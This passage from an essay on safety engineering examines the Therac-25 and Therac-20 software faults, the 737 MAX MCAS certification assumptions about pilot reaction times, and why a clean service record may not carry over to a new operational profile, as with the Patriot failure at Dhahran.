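As on Ariane 5, a number became too large for the memory set aside for it. Ariane's navigation unit treated the overflow as an error and shut down. On the Therac-25, the overflow produced a zero, a valid value meaning that no check was necessary, so the software detected no error.

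Ordinary testing was unlikely to find either of the Therac-25's faults, because each appeared only if an operator acted within a very short period. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, checked whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. At first he could not reproduce it. But he had noticed that fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger tried different editing sequences, found some that blew the fuses, and determined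 that the Therac-20 contained the fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses.

On the Therac-20 this was a nuisance. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt, but they also hid the fault. Fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, but until the Tyler accidents the staff had little reason to suspect dangerous software, and AECL had no Therac-20 injuries to investigate.

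The missing assumption of use for the Therac-20's software was roughly that independent hardware would keep the beam off if the beam's settings did not match the turntable's position. An engineer could have found the missing assumption on Ariane 5, a limit on horizontal bias, by reading the code, but nobody could have listed the faults that the Therac-20's circuits were masking, because nobody knew about them.

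AECL could still have recorded that hospitals had only used the software with those circuits in place. It could have done this without knowing of any particular fault, as long as it knew what hardware surrounded the software and where the software was reused. Even this was apparently hard to track. AECL's quality assurance manager wrote that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs had developed independently from a common base, and seems not to have known that the Therac-25 also contained Therac-20 routines. AECL did know that it was leaving out interlocks, but it lacked good evidence that the software was safe without them, and the blown fuses were evidence that it was not.

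### What an independent barrier is worth

Let F be the event that the software sets up a dangerous beam, and B the event that the interlock fails to stop it. A patient receives an overdose only if both happen:

P(overdose) = P(F) × P(B | F)

The last term is the probability that the interlock fails *given that* the software has already failed. If the two failures are independent, it equals P(B), the interlock's ordinary probability of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fails in 1 treatment out of 10,000:

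| | Calculation | Probability of an overdose | Expected overdoses in 100,000 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the interlock | 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Without it | 1/10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Removing the interlock makes an overdose ten thousand times as likely, even if the software stays the same. The Therac-20's lack of injuries revealed little about its software, because hospitals could observe only how often the software and the interlock failed together. With a good interlock, that would be rare even if the software failed often.

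The calculation depends on the interlock failing independently of the beam control. If the same program controls both, a common-cause failure like the one on Ariane 5 can disable both, and P(B | F) may be close to 1. At Yakima, the software that turned on the beam also checked the turntable. Hardware safeguards may not be independent either. The ion chambers were hardware, but the overdose itself made them give a low reading, so they were least reliable during an overdose, when the patient needed them.

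In September 1985, before the worst accidents, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install it at the time. The device might well have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong place, but probably not the two at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position and the beam settings were wrong. Preventing both kinds of accident required hardware that either checked the beam against the turntable's position or measured the beam and cut it off.

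Some hospitals added their own protection. The Vancouver clinic fitted an interlock that checked the electron gun's current, though AECL described the interlock as redundant. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), an article in the magazine *Saturday Night*, reported that Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto installed a monitor that could stop an excessive dose within a fraction of a second.

AECL's final repair plan, from July 1987, included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, a separate sensor for the turntable, and an interlock to ensure that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency could not be certain that every software problem that could cause a wrong dose had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. An independent barrier can work against faults that nobody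 has found, which is a good reason to prefer it to a search for faults.

### The fault tree of 1983

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. AECL assumed that testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the analysis. It also assumed that computer errors came from faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as alpha particles striking the electronics.

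The tree assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in the report. The numbers might have been reasonable for some rare electronic disturbance, but the labels appear to cover every way a computer could make the wrong selection. At the Tyler clinic, the computer applied the beam settings for the wrong mode twice in three weeks.

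After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected that one of the microswitches that sensed the turntable's position had failed. It could not reproduce the failure, and it told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. Yet it changed the switches and the related software and told hospitals, again implausibly, that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

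Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, suggests that AECL may have arrived at this claim by multiplying the typical failure probability of a microswitch, about 10⁻⁵, by the failure probabilities of the other interlocks. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and it omits the software. The claim also misled staff at Yakima. When a patient there developed a strange striped burn three months later, they examined her heating pad. "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine," the hospital's physicist, David Judd, told Rose.

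AECL's later safety analysis used one generic failure rate for every software event, but the analysis defended fault trees because they show which single failures and combinations of failures lead to harm. Leveson and Turner agreed about fault trees but rejected the generic rate. A fault tree's structure is useful even if its numbers are bad, and an accurate tree for the Therac-25 would have shown that a software error alone could cause an overdose.

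Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, goes further and argues that engineers can make safety decisions without estimating probabilities at all. Her example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or test. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the 54 years after that. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from excluding probabilities rather than from the rest of the programme.

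### Gaps in the evidence

No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole, so there is much less evidence than for Ariane 5. The programmer left AECL in 1986, and the company settled a lawsuit before lawyers could depose him. AECL withheld its source code from users, and the description it gave the FDA leaves some questions about the editing fault unanswered.

The history of the code comes mostly from letters and depositions, and the accounts differ. Leveson and Turner traced it to a Therac-6 program begun in 1972, with some routines borrowed from the Therac-20. In 2017, Leveson dated the software to 1974 and wrote that much of it had run on the Therac-20. The amount of shared code is therefore uncertain. The most important claim here, that both machines contained the same editing fault, has better support because Borger tested it on a working Therac-20.

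The causes of the first three overdoses are also uncertain. Rose attributed the Hamilton accident and the first Yakima accident to the counter. Miller also thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident, and the two Yakima patients had similar striped burns. Leveson and Turner regarded this as speculation. They concluded that nobody could determine which software errors were responsible, because the code was unsafe enough to contain others that no one had identified.

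### Safety as a property of the system

Leveson and Turner concluded that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used." The same editing fault blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed patients on the Therac-25, which is unusually direct evidence against the common assumption that extensive prior use makes reused software safer.

The conclusion Leveson and Turner reached doesn't excuse the software. A routine that skips a safety check every 256th pass is wrong on any machine, even if other safeguards keep it from hurting anyone. The software in the A320 at Warsaw and in Ariane 5, by contrast, did what its designers had specified. Leveson and Turner noted that coding errors are unusual in computer-related accidents, most of which come from flawed requirements.

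They also suggested that rewriting software from scratch may often be safer than reusing it. This is less convincing as a remedy for the Therac-25, because a rewrite might have removed the inherited faults but could have introduced new ones, and they warned that there will always be another bug. An independent interlock would have protected patients from both old and new faults.

In the 2017 article, Leveson judged that overconfidence in reuse was "still rampant" and that software was still replacing hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. This is an experienced investigator's opinion, not a survey finding. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them. A single software fault may then disable both the backup and the function it is supposed to guard, even though the backup looks like a second barrier on a diagram.

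## 737 MAX: a safety classification that depended on how pilots would react

The Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner designed in 1967, entered service in May 2017. Two of them crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered that this software might activate when it shouldn't, but rated the danger as moderate because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

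Boeing relied on pilots to provide the protection that separate hardware provided on the Therac-20. Engineers can test a hardware interlock on a bench, but to test whether pilots will respond in time, they have to put pilots in the situation they would face in flight. Boeing's tests left out much of that situation.

### What MCAS did

Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient 737 to compete with a new Airbus, so it gave the MAX larger engines. Because a 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount these engines higher and farther forward than on the previous model, the 737 NG. As a result, the nose tended to rise further when it was already high.

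*Angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, requires a minimum resistance in the control column when a pilot approaches a stall or manoeuvres hard. According to the FAA's summary of its MAX review (2020), the new engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

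Two surfaces on the tail control whether the nose points up or down. Pilots move the elevator by pushing or pulling the column. The larger horizontal stabilizer tilts slowly, usually by electric motor, and pilots "trim" the aircraft by setting it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling. MCAS moved the stabilizer:

1. It could activate when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted, if an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold that depended on speed.
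2. It then tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees. A full activation therefore took about 9 seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels.
4. Releasing the switches reset MCAS. If the reading was still too high 5 seconds later, MCAS activated again.

Each activation moved the stabilizer from wherever it happened to be, so incomplete corrections added up. If MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees and the pilots take back *c* degrees each time, then after *n* rounds the stabilizer is out of position by

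*n* × (2.5 − *c*) degrees

If the crew reverses only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree MCAS movement, the stabilizer is 3 degrees too far nose-down after three activations. If this error grows large enough, the elevator can no longer hold the nose up, however hard the pilots pull.

Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight and switched sides between flights. The design assumed that a high reading meant a high angle of attack. If the reading was wrong, Boeing relied on a second assumption, that the pilots would notice and correct the result.

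### Three flights with a faulty reading

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations because Boeing is an American manufacturer. Its 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, compares the two accident flights with an earlier flight on which the same problem occurred and the crew landed safely.

That earlier flight was the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the whole flight. The instruments on the two sides showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered it several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain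 then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming by hand.

On the next flight, Lion Air 610, another crew had the same faulty reading and the same alerts. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They countered MCAS twice and then extended the flaps, which kept it from activating for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

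After this accident the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The directive described repeated nose-down movements but did not mention MCAS.

Four months later, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain partly countered this activation and fully countered the next. But the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was on again, and the pilots made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board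 died.

The cutout switches also disconnect the pilots' electric trim, leaving them a wheel to turn by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The Ethiopian crew tried it, found it hard to move and turned the motor back on, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely found the right procedure only after several activations.

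### How the rating led to one sensor

Before certification, a manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail and rates the severity of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. By convention, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. The rating therefore determines how much protection the equipment needs.

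Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning that it could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload. It used four assumptions about pilots, as the NTSB reported:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counteract it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
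- The pilot acts immediately to relieve any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have memorised in training.

Boeing concluded that pilots would notice a moving trim wheel, a heavier column or a change in flight path. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a "runaway stabilizer", a malfunction they already trained for, and use the cutout switches. If pilots respond promptly, an unintended activation does little harm, and "major" is a reasonable rating.

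The rating did not require Boeing to connect a second sensor, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A catastrophic rating would have required more than one sensor, because the FAA does not accept designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and people in the industry knew that these sensors failed. The committee cited a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

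The reasoning resembles the calculation for the Therac-20's interlock. An accident requires a faulty reading and a crew that doesn't correct the result in time:

P(accident) = P(faulty reading) × P(late or wrong response | faulty reading)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flights. If crews then fail to respond properly one time in 10,000, an accident happens once in a billion flights. If they fail half the time, an accident happens once in 200,000 flights. The accident rate therefore depends heavily on how pilots perform after the sensor fails, and the failure makes their task harder. The stick shaker warns them of a stall, and they can't be sure of their speed or altitude while the nose is dropping. The Therac-25's ion chambers had a similar weakness, because they were least accurate during an overdose.

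These four assumptions were in writing, unlike the limit on horizontal bias that nobody declared for Ariane 5. Boeing used the assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. But writing them down helped little without a check that they were true for this failure.

### What the simulator test left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and watch the nose drop.

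The engineers simulated unintended MCAS activation without simulating a cause. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond regardless of the cause. The simulation therefore did not include the stick shaker or the warnings that speed or altitude readings disagreed. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include these effects either.

The test therefore measured the wrong probability. Boeing needed to know how often pilots respond promptly when a sensor has failed, but testing stabilizer movement "whatever the cause" meant, in practice, testing the simplest case, in which nothing else is wrong. Even if every pilot had passed, the result would have been little evidence of how a crew would respond with several alarms going off.

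The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the simulator's hand-turned trim wheel also did not reproduce the forces of the real one. A pilot using that simulator could not have discovered how hard the wheel would be to turn in a fast aircraft far out of trim, the conditions in which the Ethiopian crew had to turn it.

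### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would by then have moved

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing considered manageable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the 4 seconds to FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot who deliberately triggers a malfunction has to wait before correcting it, so that the test allows for an ordinary pilot's delay. The usual wait is 1 second for recognising the problem and 3 seconds for reacting.

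Manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a prediction about airline pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figures. The 3-second figure went back decades, and the review cited guidance on autopilots from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In FAA studies, some private pilots took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. In a NASA study, working airline pilots also took much longer than the times in the guidance, even for events they expected. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so they could assume 1 second without showing that pilots would recognise a problem that quickly.

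The team found a similar problem in another part of the safety analysis. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous if it happened during more extreme manoeuvres, outside normal flight. Such a failure may occur with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Boeing's analysis took into account that an aircraft is rarely in that condition, with a probability of 10⁻³, so the requirement became

10⁻³ × P(MCAS failure) ≤ 10⁻⁷, and therefore P(MCAS failure) ≤ 10⁻⁴

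This loosened the target for the equipment by a factor of a thousand. The 10⁻³ came from the FAA's flight test guide. The reviewers thought it was meant to help engineers choose flight test conditions and did not consider it suitable for this calculation. The figure had no direct part in the accidents, which began in normal flight, but engineers had again used a number from one setting in another without checking that it still applied.

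### A larger MCAS with the same rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely perform, and limited its movement of the stabilizer to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, about a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

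The change made reaction time much more important. The table shows how far a single activation could move the stabilizer before the pilots responded, assuming a rate of 0.27 degrees per second for both versions.

| Pilots respond after | With the 0.6-degree limit | With the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

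With the original limit, MCAS would have stopped by itself after about 2 seconds, so a slow crew would have been hardly worse off than a fast one. The new limit let it run for longer, and a crew that took 10 seconds to react faced more than twice the stabilizer movement that a 4-second crew did. The low-speed version could also activate soon after take-off, when the aircraft has little height to lose.

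Boeing reassessed the hazard after the redesign by having pilots evaluate it in a motion simulator, and it left the rating unchanged. *Aviation Week* reported that Boeing had failed to repeat its safety assessments for the new version. The two accounts may describe different things, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its formal safety documents. The team also found that the design of MCAS relied on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration, without enough analysis of whether they suited the new one. (Boeing had already put a weaker MCAS, with at least two sensors, on a military tanker.)

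Boeing also had evidence that some pilots might be slow to react. In November 2012, one of its engineers wrote to two test pilots about simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre at high speed and a high angle of attack. One pilot had responded in about 4 seconds with help from a colleague, while the other had taken more than 10 seconds and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The pilot who had reacted faster replied that the question needed more analysis, according to *Aviation Week*.

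Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. These describe a reaction time of about 4 seconds as typical and one of more than 10 seconds as catastrophic, because the pilot could not then stop the aircraft from flying too fast. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said he learned of the finding only while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

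The simulator test is less direct evidence than the committee suggested. It involved one pilot who reacted slowly in an extreme manoeuvre, and the stabilizer apparently kept moving until the pilot stopped it. At the later rate of 0.27 degrees per second, it would have moved 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds, far more than MCAS could move it in one activation at the time. But the test did show that a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time to react in a simulator, which gave Boeing good reason to find out how long airline pilots would take.

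In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if MCAS received a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that it would shut down immediately. That month a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim. An engineer wrote that he did not consider this a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

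Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 considered the problem. According to the minutes, they concluded that no redesign was needed because a faulty reading would also make other systems react, including the stick shaker, and MCAS was "small in comparison". However, these other warnings could also distract pilots from the movement of the stabilizer. The participants also judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than one, but Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two uncorrected activations.

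### What the FAA and the pilots were told

On the morning Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

The omission weakened the rating further. In internal documents, Boeing rated the runaway in a wind-up turn as hazardous rather than catastrophic on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise it and worked as a team. Pilots did train for a runaway stabilizer, but nobody had taught them that MCAS would stop whenever they used the trim switches and start again 5 seconds later.

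Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. This is partly supported by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. However, Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents that went to separate groups. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while important assumptions stayed in internal Boeing papers. The reviewers believed that if the FAA had been more involved, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer.

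The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as US law allows. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that did certification work on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's assumptions were sound. The reviewers did not object to delegation in principle, and it had worked on many earlier aircraft.

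### The case for Boeing, and the role of crews and maintenance

Boeing's assumptions for the MAX were consistent with existing FAA regulations and guidance. The flight test guide told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to reduce heavy control forces. After the first accident, an FAA office reviewed the certification of MCAS and said in a draft report that it had found no violations. This makes Boeing look less reckless, but following the rules did not establish that the assumptions were true.

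Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610 found problems beyond MCAS. A workshop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor during an earlier repair. A proper test after installation would have revealed the error, but the investigators could not determine whether mechanics had done one. They also criticised how the accident crew flew the aircraft by hand, worked through checklists and communicated. The crew of the previous flight had not recorded the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches in the aircraft's log, so the accident crew had no warning.

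The Ethiopian investigators' final report, from December 2022, placed the blame mainly on MCAS. The NTSB and the French accident investigation bureau both objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures available to them. (Its own report of 2019 had not analysed what the pilots did, as the NTSB pointed out when it released it.)

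The "major" rating covered every airline's crews, including inexperienced and tired ones, so it was valid only if nearly all of them would respond correctly and quickly. The NTSB may well be right that a crew could have recovered, as the earlier Lion Air crew did, but a good crew's ability to recover doesn't show that nearly all crews would. The NTSB also noted that experts generally want aircraft designed so that human errors have limited consequences, whereas with MCAS a slow response could be fatal.

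### What changed afterwards

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA required several changes to MCAS:

- It compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It stops before the stabilizer reaches a position that the pilots could not counter with the column alone.

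Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots had to complete new training. More importantly, the FAA adopted the principle that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This removed the doubtful assumption, which is safer than replacing 4 seconds with a better estimate. While applying the principle, Boeing and the FAA found another possible fault in the flight control computer that was extremely unlikely but also required pilots to act in time. Boeing therefore added a monitor that detects and shuts down wrong commands.

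This time the tests included airline pilots as well as Boeing's own. The FAA chose crews with different levels of experience from US and foreign airlines to represent the people who would fly the aircraft.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including the operation and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The House committee had found that Boeing's employees had no specific obligation to report the 10-second result.

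The NTSB's recommendations went beyond Boeing. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven, and asked the FAA to:

- have Boeing, and the makers of all other airliners certified in the United States, consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume a prompt response from pilots;
- develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and build them into its rules;
- set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require those systems on airliners.

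(The remaining recommendation was to alert foreign regulators.)

It is hard to develop a method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. A joint study by the FAA and industry concluded in 2002 that no such method existed. The NTSB thought that later research had probably produced better tools, but that manufacturers did not commonly use them and the FAA did not require them.

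Progress since then has been partial. An FAA (2024) rule, in force since 26 September 2024, makes safety assessment requirements more comprehensive and consistent across an airliner's systems, including flight controls. Manufacturers have also worked on human response. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, or GAMA (2023), reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents and treated crew assumptions, response times and the choice of representative pilots as separate topics. In December 2024 it published a method for predicting crew errors at the design stage, according to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page.

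The old response times of 1 second and 3 seconds may still be in use. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, an undated list of the agency's guidance, includes the two documents in which the Joint Authorities Technical Review found them. The list may be out of date, since it also includes the 1988 circular on safety assessments, and the FAA drafted a replacement for that circular in 2022.

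## Why a good service record may not transfer to a new use

Years of real use expose faults that no test team would have thought to look for, so a good service record is some reason to reuse a component. But the record comes from one particular use, and Ariane 4's long run of successful launches did not protect Ariane 5. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argues that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful. The usual argument for reuse, that a component has worked for years and so will be safe in the next product, leaves out the conditions under which it worked.

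### What a clean record can show

An *operational profile* is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in a given use. Call each occasion on which the component has to act a demand, and sort the demands into classes. If class *i* makes up a fraction *qᵢ* of all demands, and the component fails on that class with probability *fᵢ*, then its overall probability of failure per demand is

*p* = *q₁f₁* + *q₂f₂* + *q₃f₃* + …

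The *f*s depend on the component and the *q*s on where people use it. The same program can therefore be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. (A benchmark score for an AI model is likewise an average over the benchmark's own mix of questions.)

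Suppose a component has handled *n* demands without a failure. If its true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find how large *p* could plausibly be, set this chance to 5% and solve:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has handled *n* demands without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its probability of failure per demand is at most about 3/*n*. If the probability were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. For 100,000 such demands, the bound is 3 in 100,000.

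The rule holds only under four conditions:

- **Independent demands.** One demand must not affect the outcome of the next. A program that slowly runs out of memory breaks this condition, because its later demands are riskier than its earlier ones.
- **The same profile.** The *q*s in the new use must match those in the old.
- **An unchanged component.** This includes its settings and any equipment that corrects its mistakes.
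- **Failures that people notice.** If operators notice only one failure in ten, a clean record limits only the failures they would have noticed, and the true bound is ten times higher, at 30/*n*.

Statisticians can relax the assumption that test outcomes are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) presents a method that gives cautious bounds even when outcomes are correlated, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes some cases in which assuming independence does little harm. A changed profile is harder to correct for, because the old record may include none of the inputs that matter in the new use.

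### A fault that becomes ten thousand times more frequent

The component with 100,000 clean demands might always fail on one unusual class of input and never on anything else. That input could arrive once in a million demands in the old use but once in a hundred in the new one.

| | Old use | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure per demand | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of 100,000 demands without a failure | About 90% | Practically zero |
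| Demands needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | About 3 million | About 300 |

The clean record was to be expected, since nine out of ten components with this fault would have had one. The bound of 3 in 100,000 was correct for the old use, where the true failure rate was 30 times lower. But in the new use the failure rate is more than 300 times the bound, even though the component is unchanged.

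Collecting more evidence from the old use is an inefficient way to find this fault. About 3 million demands in the old use would give the same chance of catching it as 300 demands in the new one.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery of Patriot air-defence missiles protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checked the Army's explanation against the software. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces the failure to an error that grew the longer the computer ran.

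After a Patriot's radar detects a possible target, the computer predicts where the target will be next and processes only the radar data from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. The computer's registers had only 24 bits, so the conversion introduced an error of slightly less than one part in a million. An error in time puts the range gate in the wrong place, and the faster the target, the further off the gate is.

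| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target lost) |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its range gate was about five times too far off to track a Scud. (GAO's figures for the shift imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the Mach 5 it gives for a Scud elsewhere. At the lower speed the shift would still have been far too large.)

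The Patriot's designers meant it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to move often, running for only a few hours at each site. After four hours, the same error would have shifted the range gate by about 9 metres for a Mach 2 target. In the Gulf, crews kept the batteries in fixed positions, left them running and used them against much faster missiles. Running time went up about 25-fold and target speed about threefold, and the shift grew by the product of the two.

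No number of successful short deployments could have revealed the danger. The demands were also not independent, because the chance of failure depended on the time since the crew last restarted the computer.

The Army did get a warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The Patriot loses a Scud at a shift of 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was

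8 × 50/20 = 20 hours

Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews were not running their batteries for 8 hours or more at a time. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the error small. The battery could then have tracked the missile, although it might still have failed to intercept it.

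The Israeli data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had connected to their Patriots. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. As a result, the Army had little detailed data on how its own batteries were performing.

### MCAS on the tanker and on the 737 MAX

The KC-46, a military refuelling tanker, already had a version of MCAS. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on the tanker was sufficient evidence for the MAX. The official investigations support a weaker claim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because it was already operating on the tanker.

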